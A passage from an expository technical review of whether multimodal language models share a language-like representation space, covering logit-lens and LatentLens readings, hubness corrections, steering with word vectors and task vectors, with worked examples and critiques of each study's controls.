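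The image test used 1,000 captioned photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, and two models with 7 billion parameters: LLaVA, an adapted model, and Chameleon, a native one. The sound test used 1,000 ten-second clips from the VGGSound collection, with labels such as "duck quacking", and the audio-language model SALMONN. In all three models, the hidden states of matching pairs were closer than those of non-matching pairs.

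Wu and colleagues point out that none of these models had a training objective that directly rewards similarity between modalities. But LLaVA's image encoder is CLIP, which learned to place images near their captions, so some of the similarity in LLaVA may come from CLIP. Chameleon has no such encoder, so its result is better evidence that a shared space can emerge from predicting tokens.

The gap is an average, so it would still be positive if half the photographs were much closer to their own captions than to other captions and the other half were slightly further away. A stricter test would count how often a photograph's own caption is the closest of all 1,000.

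### Controlling for shared words

Two inputs can also have similar states because they contain the same words. In the arithmetic test, the states for "5+3" and "five plus three" were close, but a numeral and its number word already have similar input vectors, so a model that only averaged those vectors would produce close states too. Wu and colleagues therefore also compared expressions with the same value but different numbers, such as "5+3" and "two plus six". The states for these were still closer than those for expressions with different values.

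Wu and colleagues applied a tighter control to sentences paired with a formal description of their meaning. For "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake", the description lists a selling event with Eleanor as the agent, Evelyn as the recipient and the cake as the thing sold. The sentence and its description share most of their words, so they swapped the two names in the description, which made Evelyn the seller. The swapped version contains the same words as the correct one, so any difference in similarity must come from who did what.

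Across 2,233 such sentences, the correct description was still closer than the swapped one. The result held when Wu and colleagues also shuffled the order of the description's parts. BLOOM was the exception and did little better than chance, which they tentatively attribute to its being the weakest model.

The image and sound tests had no control this strict. A photograph shares no words with its caption, but it shares a topic, and a random caption usually describes a different one. A model could therefore pass even if its hidden states encoded only that a picture contains a dog. The equivalent of the name swap would compare a photograph of a dog chasing a cat with the captions "a dog chasing a cat" and "a cat chasing a dog". Yoon and colleagues tested measures of similarity between separate models, and those measures failed on near-miss captions of this kind, so states within one model might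 fail too.

### A worked example of the logit lens

Suppose a researcher applies the logit lens to a model with hidden states of three numbers and a vocabulary of four words, and the state at some image position is (2, 1, 3). The score of a word is the dot product of its vector with the state:

| Word | Output vector | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | (1, 1, 0) | 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 | 70% |
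| square | (1, 0, 0) | 2 + 0 + 0 = 2 | 26% |
| the | (−1, 2, 0) | −2 + 2 + 0 = 0 | 3% |
| green | (−1, 1, 0) | −2 + 1 + 0 = −1 | 1% |

The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. For "red" this is 20.1 / 28.8, or about 70 percent.

The third number in the state is the largest, but it doesn't affect the scores because every word vector has a zero in that position. The lens therefore can't show what the model stores there.

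The probabilities also always add up to 100 percent, so some word must come first. If the state were (0.1, 0.05, 50), almost all of it would lie in the invisible direction, yet "red" would still come first with 28 percent, barely more than the 25 percent each word would get by chance. A list of top words therefore means little without the probabilities or a comparison with words that should not fit.

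### English words in the middle of Chinese text

Wu and colleagues tested the anchoring inequality by comparing the probabilities of the same word in two languages. They gave the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 the beginnings of 1,000 passages from the Chinese Wikipedia. At every layer, they compared the probability of the next Chinese word with that of its English translation. In the early layers, neither was more probable than a random token. After layer 17, the English word was clearly more probable than the Chinese one, and it remained so until layer 31, one layer before the end.

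Baichuan-2 showed the reverse pattern. When it processed English text, its middle layers were closer to Chinese words. This suggests that the anchor is whichever language dominated training, rather than English in particular.

The test covers only simple cases, where the next Chinese token is a complete word with a dictionary translation that the lens can identify from a single token. In a sentence meaning "Today is a happy day", only the word for "today" qualified.

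The lens also shows what a model is about to produce more than what it has just taken in. Wu and colleagues found that at commas inside lists in Python programs, Llama-2's early and middle layers favoured the word "and" over the next item in the code. "And" is a natural way to continue an English list after a comma.

### Words for parts of an image

The lens reads a hidden state as a prediction of what comes next, which makes it awkward to use on images, because a model like LLaVA never learned to continue a picture. Wu and colleagues still found words that fit, such as the colour names in plain-coloured images. Their peak of just over 20 percent is an average over 2,304 positions, 576 for each of four colours. They used "white" as a baseline because none of the images was white.

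The question about colour came before the image, so the word "color" may have pushed the image states towards colour words in general, though it could not have indicated which colour was correct. Placing the image first would show what it contributes on its own.

Results for natural photographs were less uniform. In both LLaVA and Chameleon, the nouns in a photograph's caption had higher probabilities at its image positions than the nouns in an unrelated caption. Wu and colleagues then ran a more local test using COCO's object outlines. If a dog covered more than half of a patch, the lens should give "dog" a higher probability at that position than a randomly chosen category. In LLaVA, the correct label was much more probable than the random one. In Chameleon, it was more probable in only one middle layer, and the difference was not statistically significant.

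Chameleon passed the similarity test but nearly failed this readability test. This may be because Chameleon also learned to generate images, so its states at image positions have to help predict the next piece of the picture as well as later text. It may also represent objects in directions that differ from the output vectors of their names. Word vectors can still affect Chameleon despite the near-null result, since Wu and colleagues changed its answers by inserting them.

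### LatentLens

The logit lens compares every layer with the same output vectors, although states in early layers may have a quite different format. A variant, the embedding lens, uses the input word vectors and has the same weakness in later layers. Both can return only single vocabulary entries, many of which are fragments of words. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, proposed comparing image states with the hidden states of words inside sentences. Their method works as follows:

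1. Run a large collection of phrases through the model's language backbone. They used about 3 million short descriptions of parts of photographs, such as "multiple cows standing in a field".
2. Store the hidden state of each token at eight layers, from near the input to near the output, with at most 20 different contexts per vocabulary entry and layer.
3. Run an image through the full model and take the hidden state at one image position after some layer.
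4. Compute its cosine similarity with every stored vector from every stored layer.
5. Return the five closest, each with the phrase it came from.

For a patch that shows a church tower, the nearest vector might belong to "clocks" in a phrase about a tower with clocks, and the phrase can help explain the match. In a sample of 50 readable cases, Krojer and colleagues judged the phrase more informative than the word alone in 64 percent and misleading in 8 percent. The stored vectors take up about 26 gigabytes per backbone, but using one percent of them gave nearly the same results.

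The study tested 15 vision-language models. Nine combined one of three language backbones (OLMo, Llama-3 and Qwen2) with one of three image encoders, and only the connector was trained, on detailed captions. The other six were ready-made. GPT-5 judged the five words from each lens against the marked image patch. A position counted as interpretable if at least one word named something visible in the patch, described a related idea, or named something elsewhere in the picture.

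LatentLens made 68 percent of image positions interpretable, averaged over all models and layers, compared with 32 percent for the embedding lens and 24 percent for the logit lens. A tuned version of the logit lens, tested on four of the models, did worse than the plain one on three of them. A researcher using only the older lenses could have concluded that most image states have no verbal description.

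The 68 percent score is more impressive if a lens would score low without a real match. The judge agreed with human annotators in 84 percent of cases, but the criterion is generous. Krojer and colleagues provide two reference points from the combination of OLMo and CLIP, which scored 72 percent under normal training. After only 800 training examples, before the connector had learned much, the score was about 12 percent. When they instead trained the connector to answer whether an object was at the top or the bottom of the picture, the score was about 38 percent, and the words that still counted as matches were a few generic ones, such as "upper", "background" and "outside".

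The 38 percent is probably the fairer baseline, since it shows what score a handful of all-purpose words can get from this judge. The normal score is still well above it. The comparison also shows that the readability of image states depends partly on the training task. Both versions used the same encoder, backbone and form of connector, but only training on captions produced specific descriptions.

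The individual words are not very stable. When Krojer and colleagues repeated the training with a different random seed, the score barely changed, but on average only 2.5 of the five nearest tokens stayed the same. The new words had similar meanings, so the lens is more reliable for the topic of a patch than for the exact word the model has supposedly assigned to it.

### Vectors that are close to everything

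LatentLens did less well on some of the ready-made models, averaging only 33 to 35 percent on Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B. In a November 2026 update, Krojer and colleagues traced the low scores to a few text vectors that were the nearest neighbours of most image positions, whatever the picture showed.

This is a known problem when searching for neighbours among vectors with many dimensions. *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings* (2026) calls it "hubness", a term unrelated to the semantic hub. As the number of dimensions grows, a few points near the centre of the data tend to appear in the neighbour lists of many others.

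In an invented two-dimensional example, an image of a dog has the state (10, 1) and an image of a car has the state (10, −1). The text vectors are (1, 3) for "dog", (1, −3) for "car" and (4, 0) for "thing". The dog image has a cosine similarity of 0.41 with "dog", 0.22 with "car" and 0.995 with "thing". The car image is also closest to "thing", so the lens returns the same useless word for both images.

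Subtracting the average image state, (10, 0), from both images and the average text vector, (2, 0), from the three words turns the dog image into (0, 1) and "dog" into (−1, 3). Their similarity is now 0.95, and the dog image's similarity with "thing" falls to 0. Krojer and colleagues used z-scores, which also divide each dimension by its typical spread, and calculated the averages and spreads from separate inputs. With this correction, the three models whose interpretability had dropped the most stayed at roughly 50 to 80 percent in every layer.

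In the example, the dog image was closer to "dog" than to "car" even before the correction. The similarity test would have found a match where the lens returned "thing", because the test compares matching with non-matching pairs and does not account for any third vector that is closer. A model can therefore pass the similarity test even when its hidden states look unreadable through the lens.

The z-scoring correction moves the image states and the text vectors to a common centre before comparing them. It does not use information about which image belongs with which text, so it cannot create the matches. But the backbone works with the uncorrected states, and the image and text states can occupy different regions even when the score after z-scoring is high. A high score shows only that they vary in corresponding directions, not that they lie close together.

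### Early image states and middle-layer text

LatentLens stores text vectors from several layers, so it can also show which stage of text processing an image state resembles most. In OLMo with the encoder SigLIP, image states at the input had most of their nearest neighbours in layer 8 rather than the input layer. In Qwen2 with SigLIP, image states at every depth had their nearest neighbours in layer 16. Krojer and colleagues call this jump to later layers the Mid-Layer Leap, and they also found it in all six ready-made models.

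They attribute this to text and images entering the backbone at different stages of processing. The input vector for "bank" is the same in every sentence, and the backbone takes several layers to add the context that distinguishes a riverbank from a lender. An image patch has already passed through an encoder that combined it with the rest of the picture. In the models with frozen backbones, text states changed quickly, with similarity to their starting vectors often falling below 0.4 by layer 4, while image states often stayed above 0.8 into the middle layers.

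The evidence for this explanation is decent but incomplete. The store holds only eight layers, so "layer 8" is approximate. A few hub vectors from one layer could also produce a constant match like the one in Qwen2. The November correction covers interpretability scores but not the layer comparison.

Wu and colleagues compared images and captions at the same layer. If the finding holds, an image state at layer 0 may correspond best to text at layer 8, and a same-layer test would miss that correspondence. The results would then suggest that the two modalities become similar only in the middle of the network. Image states may instead already start in a form that text reaches only after several layers.

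When an image state hardly changes between layers, finding it readable at nine layers is closer to one observation than to nine. This applies less to models whose backbones were also trained on images. In Qwen2-VL, for example, the similarity of image states to their starting vectors fell from 0.96 to 0.10.

*What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) points out that reading states with the output matrix cannot separate meaning that was already in the connector's output from meaning that the backbone added. A lens applied only to later layers has this limit, but readings at the input do not, because no backbone layer has acted yet. The training history of OLMo with CLIP suggests that the meaning comes from the connector. After 8,000 examples, 67 percent of positions were interpretable at layers 0 and 1, compared with 17 percent in deeper layers. By 48,000 examples, all layers had reached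 about 75 percent.

A different kind of lens also shows readable content from the start. In *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026) began with the attention heads that vision-language models use to read printed words. Attention heads are components that copy information from some positions to others. Replacing the outputs of the most important 10 percent of heads with their averages destroyed the models' ability to transcribe text. When the researchers directed the same heads at a bird's wing, Qwen3-VL-8B produced the word "feathers".

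They then summed these heads' weight matrices and applied the sum to image states before using the logit lens. On COCO photographs, this "verbalization lens" gave much higher probabilities to objects that were present than to absent ones, starting at layer 0 for two of the models. The plain logit lens separated the two clearly only in late layers. The words were often Chinese in the Qwen models, which come from a Chinese company.

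The improvement was smaller for locating objects. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the overlap between the marked region and the real one was 0.190 out of 1, compared with 0.167 for randomly chosen heads and 0.161 for the plain logit lens. Feucht and colleagues also found their lens about as good as LatentLens on three models and 40.5 percentage points better on LLaVA-NeXT-34B. The last comparison predates the correction for hub vectors, which affected this very model, so the corrected difference may be much smaller.

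### An encoder that never saw text

The word-like content could come from the encoder. CLIP and SigLIP both learned from images with captions, so their features may already follow the categories of language. Krojer and colleagues included DINOv2, which learned from images alone, to test this. Its states turned out to be just as readable. The table shows the average percentage of interpretable positions for four of their models, with the quality of the captions each model wrote, on a scale from 1 to 10:

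| Backbone and encoder | Logit lens | LatentLens | Caption quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 with SigLIP | 7.1 | 62.3 | 6.95 |
| Llama-3 with DINOv2 | 7.2 | 77.4 | 4.46 |
| Qwen2 with SigLIP | 10.8 | 74.3 | 6.77 |
| OLMo with CLIP | 34.3 | 72.3 | 6.60 |

An encoder therefore does not need to be trained on text for its images to become readable. The system still relied on text, because the connector learned from captions averaging 167 words. The result fits the top-or-bottom experiment, in which the training task determined how readable the states were.

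The model with the most readable states in the table also wrote the worst captions. The three models with DINOv2, including this one, scored between 4.3 and 4.6 for caption quality, while the other six scored at least 6.6. The generous criterion for interpretability may explain part of this. When a picture contained printed words, LatentLens recovered the exact words from OLMo with CLIP, but with DINOv2 it returned generic ones such as "screenshot". Both count as interpretable, but only the exact words would help a model answer a question about the text. A high readability score therefore doesn't reliably indicate how much useful detail the states contain.

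### A lens can return only what is in its store

A more basic objection is that all of these lenses rank the items in a store and return the closest. If the store contains only text, the result will be text, whatever format the model uses. Calling the nearest word "what the model thinks" therefore mistakes a property of the lens for a property of the model.

The results are still informative despite this objection. If the lens could find fitting words for any vector, it would also have succeeded on the barely trained connector, and it did not. Successful readings show that the image states contain information about what is in the picture, arranged so that a comparison with text vectors can recover it, but not that the model holds or uses that information as words.

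The reverse experiment, which turns text states into images, illustrates the difference. In *The Elephant in the Question*, Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro (2026) studied unified models, which can generate both images and text. They took the hidden state of a text token, inserted it into the request "a photo of a thing" in place of "thing", and had the model's own image generator draw the result. When asked which continent the biggest land animal lives on, the models answered "Africa" without mentioning an elephant, but the hidden state at the word "animal" produced a picture of one.

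They repeated this with up to 16 such questions in five models, using only questions that a model answered correctly. The pictures showed the unnamed object in at least two thirds of the cases in every model. Three text-based lenses, applied to the same states, placed the object's name among their top ten words for at most four questions per model. A stricter test used pairs of descriptions with the same last word, such as an animal with a long trunk and a plant with a thick trunk. Both pictures were right in only 2 to 8 of 30 pairs, depending on the model.

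Readable image states don't prove that a model works in words, since by the same reasoning these results would prove that it works in pictures when it reads text. A simpler interpretation is that text and image states correspond well enough for a researcher to translate in either direction. That supports a shared space, but it doesn't show that language has a special place in it.

The similarities are also low enough that image states could be partly in another format. In several of Krojer and colleagues' models, the best match for an image state at layer 16 typically had a cosine similarity of either 0.15 to 0.2 or 0.35 to 0.4. Squaring the cosine gives the share of the image state's squared length that lies along the text vector, which is 16 percent at 0.4 and only 4 percent at 0.2. Several text vectors together could account for more. When the researchers used GPT-4o to rewrite phrases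 for 20 image positions and kept the closest ones, the similarity rose by an average of only 0.017.

The objection only partly applies to the verbalization lens, because its matrix comes from heads the model uses to turn printed text into words. The lens shows that the model has machinery that can extract words from image states. Feucht and colleagues also changed captions by editing the states in the directions those heads read. But the model may not need these heads for ordinary questions about objects. Disabling them in Qwen3-VL-2B did not affect performance on yes-or-no and counting questions, and it hurt performance on other questions only slightly more than disabling random heads.

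### Readable information in wrong answers

In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model answers correctly when the right word can be read from its hidden states. They asked about the colour, material or shape of an object, such as a red traffic light that a model calls green. They applied the logit lens to the image positions inside the object's outline and checked whether the correct word ranked above the alternatives. A simple classifier then combined the results from all layers to decide whether the model had encoded both the object and its attribute. The image came before the question, so its states could not depend on what the user asked.

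The evidence for the right answer was present in an estimated 84.4 percent of the cases where LLaVA-1.6-7B answered wrongly and 70.0 percent of those where Qwen2.5-VL-7B did. The classifier can give both false positives and false negatives, so the researchers also derived bounds from how its output changed when they made the object easier or harder to see. The lower bounds were 77.5 percent for LLaVA and 61.0 percent for Qwen.

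"Readable" is meant weakly here. The word "red" only has to rank above the other colours, and may still rank far below thousands of unrelated words. The classifier also learned from labelled examples how to interpret the ranks. Even so, the result shows that a model does not necessarily use the information that can be read from its states. The model may have failed to retrieve the word-like information, or it may normally answer from other information in the image states, which happened to be wrong. The lens cannot distinguish between these explanations.

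Krojer and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own work. When a reviewer asked how they knew that the words LatentLens finds influence the model's behaviour, their short answer was "we don't". They had tried setting up to 30 percent of the image states to zero, either the more interpretable ones or the less interpretable ones, to see which harmed the captions more. Because some backbones behaved strangely, they considered the results too preliminary to report. They expect that pushing an image state towards a different word would often change the caption, but they have not tested this.

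## Changing what a model perceives by inserting word vectors

An experimenter can insert the word vector for "green" into a model's hidden states for a red square and check whether the model then reports green. Unlike a lens, this tests whether word-like states can affect the answer. Wu and colleagues used English words in this way to change how models handled Spanish and Chinese text, arithmetic, code, images and sound.

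### The procedure

Most of these experiments use a steering vector, which an experimenter adds to hidden states to push the output towards a chosen meaning. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose two contrasting words, such as "good" and "bad".
2. Take a vector for each word and subtract one from the other. This removes much of what the words share, such as being English adjectives.
3. Multiply the difference by a number c, the strength.
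4. Add the result to the hidden state at a chosen layer and position while the model processes an input.
5. Let the model finish, and compare its output with what it produces without the change.

As a formula:

new state = old state + c × (vector of the wanted word − vector of the unwanted word)

*Activation Addition* showed that inserting a word vector can change a model's output without labelled data or further training. A model given the words "I hate you because" continued with an insult. With a vector for "love" added, it continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

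A steering vector can also have unintended effects. If the model stopped right after the change, each vocabulary word's score would shift by c times the dot product of its output vector and the word difference. In the earlier logit lens example, the state was (2, 1, 3) and the output vectors were (1, 1, 0) for "red", (−1, 1, 0) for "green" and (−1, 2, 0) for "the". The difference "green" minus "red" is (−2, 0, 0). Adding it with c = 1 lowers the score of "red" from 3 to 1 and raises "green" from −1 to 1, but it also raises "the" from 0 to 2, so "the" now comes first. A larger c does not help, because "the" gains as much as "green". Researchers therefore also check whether steered text is still fluent and relevant.

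The inserted vectors can be output word vectors or hidden states. Output word vectors are simpler, and the logit lens suggests using them. If a state lies close to a word's output vector, adding that vector should strengthen the word's meaning. Wu and colleagues used output vectors for code, images and sound, but not for Spanish and Chinese, because the output vectors of different languages are often aligned. The difference between the vectors for "good" and "bad" may be almost the same as the difference between those for "bueno" and "malo". Adding the English difference would then directly make "bueno" more likely, even if the model had no shared space in its middle layers. For languages and arithmetic, they used the hidden states that the model computes for the words at an intermediate layer.

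### Sentiment in Spanish and Chinese

For the language experiment, Wu and colleagues took the beginnings of 1,000 Spanish texts and 1,000 Chinese product reviews and let Llama-3 and Llama-2 continue them. They ran "Good" and "Bad" through the model, subtracted the hidden states at layer 17, multiplied the difference by 5 and added it at layer 17 at the start of the text. For comparison, they did the same with "Bueno" and "Malo" in Spanish and the corresponding words in Chinese. A separate classifier then scored the sentiment of each continuation, with higher scores for more positive text. The table shows averages over ten runs:

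| Model and text | No steering | Negative, text's own language | Negative, English | Positive, text's own language | Positive, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, Spanish | 0.143 | 0.125 | 0.139 | 0.175 | 0.159 |
| Llama-3, Chinese | 0.178 | 0.152 | 0.161 | 0.153 | 0.179 |
| Llama-2, Spanish | 0.144 | 0.143 | 0.097 | 0.164 | 0.149 |
| Llama-2, Chinese | 0.223 | 0.117 | 0.156 | 0.359 | 0.227 |

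Wu and colleagues conclude that English words steer about as well as words in the language of the text. The English vectors moved the average in the intended direction in all eight cases. If they had no effect, each row's three English-related averages would fall in the right order only one time in six, so all four rows are very unlikely to be right by chance.

The effects are small, however. In Llama-3, none of the four English shifts is larger than about 1.5 times its standard error, and one is only 0.001. The clearest English effect is in Llama-2, where "Bad" lowered the score of Spanish text from 0.144 to 0.097. The largest shift in the table, from 0.223 to 0.359 with Chinese words, also degraded the text. Its average perplexity, a measure of how unexpected another model finds the text, rose from about 15 to 546.

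### Arithmetic and code

The arithmetic experiment had a stricter criterion for success. A model given "4=1+" should write "3". Wu and colleagues tried to make it write "2" instead and then complete the sum correctly, as "4=1+2+1". They built the steering vector from English number words and added it only at the plus sign, at layer 25 in Llama-3 and layer 30 in Llama-2.

The hidden state at a word mostly reflects what comes next, so the experiment took the state for "three" from the words before it rather than from "three" itself. It used the state at the end of a phrase such as "Eight equals to five plus", where the model should be about to produce "three". Across 846 sums, the models wrote the lower number followed by "+1" more than 90 percent of the time at the best intervention strength.

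Wu and colleagues take the "+1" as evidence that the change affected the model's reasoning and not just the next symbol. But once the model has written "2", its input includes "4=1+2", and it can add what is missing from that alone. To test this, an experimenter could type "4=1+2" without any steering and count how often the model continues with "+1". In the smaller Llama-2 models, which have 32 layers, a change at layer 30 comes just before the output, so it also provides little evidence about a hub in the middle layers.

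The code experiment used Python's "range" function, which produces a sequence of numbers. The calls "range(5)" and "range(0, 5)" both give the numbers from 0 to 4, but only the second includes the starting point. Each argument of a Python function has a name, such as "start" or "end". Wu and colleagues had found that just before Llama-2 writes an argument, the representations in its early and middle layers are closer to the argument's name than to the expression it is about to write.

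They therefore subtracted the output vector of "end" from that of "start" and added the difference at the opening bracket, at layer 17. Up to 67 percent of the 159 single-argument calls changed to the form with an explicit 0. The word "start" does not appear in the new code, so the model was not just repeating it. But the longer form is also a common way to write the same call. Llama-3 usually wrote it without steering, so the test used only Llama-2. Some of the changes could have come from any disturbance at the bracket that changed the model's original output.

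### Replacing one of two colours

For images, Wu and colleagues replaced the hidden states instead of adding to them. They used Chameleon, the native model whose image states were barely readable with the logit lens in the object-outline test. Each picture showed two of the colours red, green, blue and black. At the positions of one colour, they overwrote the hidden states with the output vector of a third colour's name minus that of the original colour's name. They did this at every layer from a starting layer onward, then asked the model which two colours the image contained.

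If the picture showed red and blue and the inserted word was "green", only "green and blue" counted as correct. In the best layers, the model gave the intended answer in over 80 percent of 48 cases.

With a single colour, the result would have been hard to interpret. A model might output "green" because the inserted vector makes that word more likely everywhere, without representing green as part of the picture. In the two-colour design, this general bias should also affect the report of blue, so the answer would count as a failure.

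Chameleon might still pass this test without treating "green" as a colour it sees. If it can copy words from image positions into its answer, it could copy "green" from one half of the picture and recognise blue in the other half as usual. A question whose answer is not the inserted word would be a better test. Wu and colleagues tried asking about flags with the two colours and about where the colours were, but Chameleon could not answer such questions even without an intervention.

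Overwriting also removes everything the positions held before, including any information about red that was not word-like, so we can't tell from the high success rate which part of the original states the model normally uses. The patch positions' large influence is also puzzling, given how Chameleon passes information from images to text.

### Asking whether a sound comes from a mammal

The sound experiment does use a question whose answer differs from the inserted word. Wu and colleagues played 1,000 animal sounds to SALMONN and asked, "Is this animal a mammal?" At layer 13, they added the output vector for a new animal's name and subtracted the one for the real animal's name. If the sound came from a dog and the new word was "duck", the answer should move from "Yes" towards "No".

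To answer the question, the model has to combine the inserted word "duck" with the knowledge that ducks are not mammals, rather than just repeat the word. The researchers also steered in the opposite direction, from non-mammals to mammals, so a vector that always favoured "No" would have failed half the test.

They measured the probability of "Yes" as a share of the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". As the steering strength increased, this share moved in the intended direction for both groups. But the averages they plot all lie between roughly 0.55 and 0.75, so "Yes" remained more likely than "No" on average, even for mammal sounds steered towards non-mammals. The shift therefore does not show that the model usually changed its answer.

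Part of the shift could also occur because the added vector destroys the model's information about the sound. The averages for mammals and non-mammals would then move towards each other because the model could no longer distinguish the groups, and this would look like successful steering until the averages met.

### What a stricter test would need

The experiments give good evidence that these models can use English word vectors inserted into the states of other data types. The arithmetic and colour results are too specific to be explained by random damage. The experiments are weaker evidence of how the models process ordinary inputs.

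The stimuli were simple: plain colours, one-digit changes and single animals. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and most have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for current models. Wu and colleagues plotted results across a range of layers or strengths, but the figures above 80 and 90 percent are the highest points on those curves. With 48 cases, a success rate just over 80 percent would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points even if they had chosen the layer in advance.

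The changed states may also be unlike any that occur in normal use. In the colour experiment, the same vector filled every position of one colour and stayed constant from layer to layer, whereas normal states change. The vector's strength is a related problem. *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, which tested steering a Llama model to talk about the Eiffel Tower, found that steering worked best at a strength of about half the typical size of a layer's activations, and that the range of useful strengths was narrow. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering* (Gao, 2026) adds that the same vector for the same concept can work on one input and fail on the next, so a good average at the best strength can hide many failures.

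A stricter version of these experiments would add several controls:

- Random vectors of the same length, inserted at the same layer and positions. This matters most for the "range" and mammal experiments, where mere disruption could look like success.
- Differences between unrelated words, such as "chair" minus "table", to check that the meaning of the vector matters and not just its resemblance to word vectors.
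- A layer and a strength chosen on one set of examples and tested on another.
- Hidden states copied from a real image of the new colour. These would show how much any change at those positions can achieve, and give a standard for judging the word vectors.
- Questions about parts of the input that should not change, to detect wider damage.

Even with all of these controls, the experiments would test only whether inserting word vectors is enough to change an answer. To test whether the model depends on word-like information, researchers would also need to remove that information from the hidden states, for example with concept erasure.

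### Carrying a task from text to images

*Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations* (Luo, Darrell and Bar, 2024) included some of these improvements. It tested whether a model represents a task in the same way when it learns the task from text and from images. The study used six tasks, such as giving an animal's Latin name or a country's capital.

In the Latin task, the model first reads five text examples, such as "Gray Wolf" followed by "Canis lupus". The researchers copy the hidden state at the last marker between a question and its answer. They then show the model a picture of another animal, without indicating the task, and insert the copied state, called a task vector, at the corresponding position and layer. Without the task vector, the models almost never gave the required answer, so if they give the Latin name with it, the vector must have supplied the information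 about what to do with the picture.

The table shows the average accuracy. Always giving the most common answer would score 0.14.

| Model | Image examples in the prompt | Text examples in the prompt | Task vector from text examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | not possible | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Mantis-Fuyu | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| Idefics2 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.51 |

A single vector worked better than the full text examples it came from. According to Luo and colleagues, models that see text examples followed by a picture tend to ignore the examples and describe the picture or repeat the input. Inserting the vector makes them apply the task. The result also held in Mantis-Fuyu, which has no separate pretrained image encoder and learned from images and text together.

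These numbers are more trustworthy than the accuracy at whichever layer scored best, because the researchers chose the layer on 30 examples per task and measured accuracy on 100 others. But on two of LLaVA's six tasks, naming an animal's young and naming a food's flavour, the task vector did no better than always giving the most common answer.

Task vectors also carried over from a language model to the multimodal model built on it. Luo and colleagues took them from Vicuna, the language model that became LLaVA-1.5's backbone, before it had any training on images. The vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with LLaVA's own, compared with 0.58 for mismatched pairs. When the researchers inserted them into LLaVA, accuracy on pictures was 0.37, slightly higher than the 0.32 with LLaVA's own vectors. An adapted model can therefore process images using a function that its backbone learned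 from text alone.

In another test, Idefics2 received a question about a picture in its prompt, while the inserted vector represented a different question about the same picture. The model answered the second question in 36 percent of cases. When the researchers put that question into the system prompt as text instead, the model answered it in only 9 percent.

*Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models* puts the same idea to practical use. The researchers extracted vectors for concepts such as "counting" and "spatial relationships" from the text backbone and added them while the model processed images. Performance improved by up to 34.2 percent on counting tasks and 15.8 percent on spatial ones. Merely repeating an inserted word would be unlikely to make the model's answers about real pictures more accurate.

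However, all of these vectors represent what to do with a picture, not what it shows. Luo and colleagues found that in a middle layer of Idefics2, task vectors grouped by task, whether they came from text or images, while the states for the images and text themselves still grouped largely by modality. So the evidence for a shared space is stronger for tasks than for the content of images, and a model could represent tasks in a shared space while still representing content separately for each modality.

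### Steering only the image or only the text

In *Through the LENS*, Kachko, Lapid and colleagues (2026) investigated the content of images more directly, using LLaVA-1.5-7B and the newer Qwen3-VL-8B. They sorted the hidden states of each layer they studied into 8,192 neighbourhoods of similar states. They assigned a neighbourhood to a modality if at least 80 percent of its states came from that modality, and otherwise classed it as mixed. Another model then labelled a sample of the neighbourhoods based on typical image patches and pieces of text from each.

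To steer the model, they moved hidden states part of the way towards the centre of a neighbourhood:

new state = (1 − α) × old state + α × centre

With α at 0 nothing changes, and with α at 1 the centre replaces the state. The researchers used values between 0.15 and 0.8. This keeps the new state between the original state and the centre, both of which are defined by the model's own states, whereas adding a large vector can push the state far outside its normal range. They could also restrict the change to image positions or to text positions. A judge model scored each output from 0 to 2 for how well it expressed the concept and from 0 to 2 for fluency, and the researchers combined the two scores.

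At layer 8 of LLaVA, moving image positions towards image neighbourhoods gave a median score of 1.31. Moving them towards text neighbourhoods did almost as well, at 1.24, and moving text positions towards image neighbourhoods gave 0.92. Concepts can therefore cross between modalities in both directions.

But LLaVA had no mixed neighbourhoods at layer 8, 55 at layer 16, and 472 at layer 29, which was still under 6 percent of the total. Text states could steer the model from image positions even though image and text states occupied different regions. Successful steering across modalities therefore does not establish that matching images and text lie close together. The later layers may be able to use both kinds of state wherever they appear.

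Qwen3-VL showed a different pattern, with 464 mixed neighbourhoods at layer 9, 61 at layer 18 and 128 at layer 27. This model feeds image features into several early layers, which may explain the early mixing. Testing only a single layer could give opposite impressions of the two models.

Kachko and colleagues also tried a method closer to the one Wu and colleagues used for sentiment. They computed the average difference between sentences about a concept and neutral sentences, and added it to the hidden states. This scored only 0.09 at image positions in layer 8 of LLaVA, with concepts from image neighbourhoods. Text-derived vectors can evidently succeed or fail at the same positions depending on how they are applied, so a failure with one method is weak evidence against a shared space.

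The scores show what steering can achieve at its best, not what a strength fixed in advance would achieve. For each concept, the researchers kept the result at the best of 15 strengths, then took the median across concepts. They scored the comparison methods the same way. When steering image positions, they also gave the model a plain grey picture, which contained little to contradict the new concept. People who rated 80 of the outputs broadly agreed with the judge model.

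### Is the hub English or neutral?

If an English word vector changes an answer, the shared space may be organised around English, or it may be neutral between languages, with English words as the nearest labels for its concepts, as Wendler and colleagues suggested for Llama-2. Two intervention studies of text-only models reached different conclusions.

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, argue for a neutral space. They first used activation patching to find where Llama-2 represents the language and the concept in a translation task. One prompt asked for the German word for "book" in Italian, and another for the French word for "lemon" in Chinese. They copied the state at the end of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time:

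| Layer of the copied state | Output of the second prompt |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 16–31 | "Book" in Italian |

Between layers 12 and 16, the copied state changed the language but not the concept. The model therefore determines the output language before the concept. This fits a model that represents language and concept separately, but also one that has a different version of each concept for every language and translates between them.

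To decide between these, Dumas and colleagues averaged the hidden states for the same concept across several source languages. If a state is the sum of a concept part and a language part, the average is:

average state = concept part + average of the language parts

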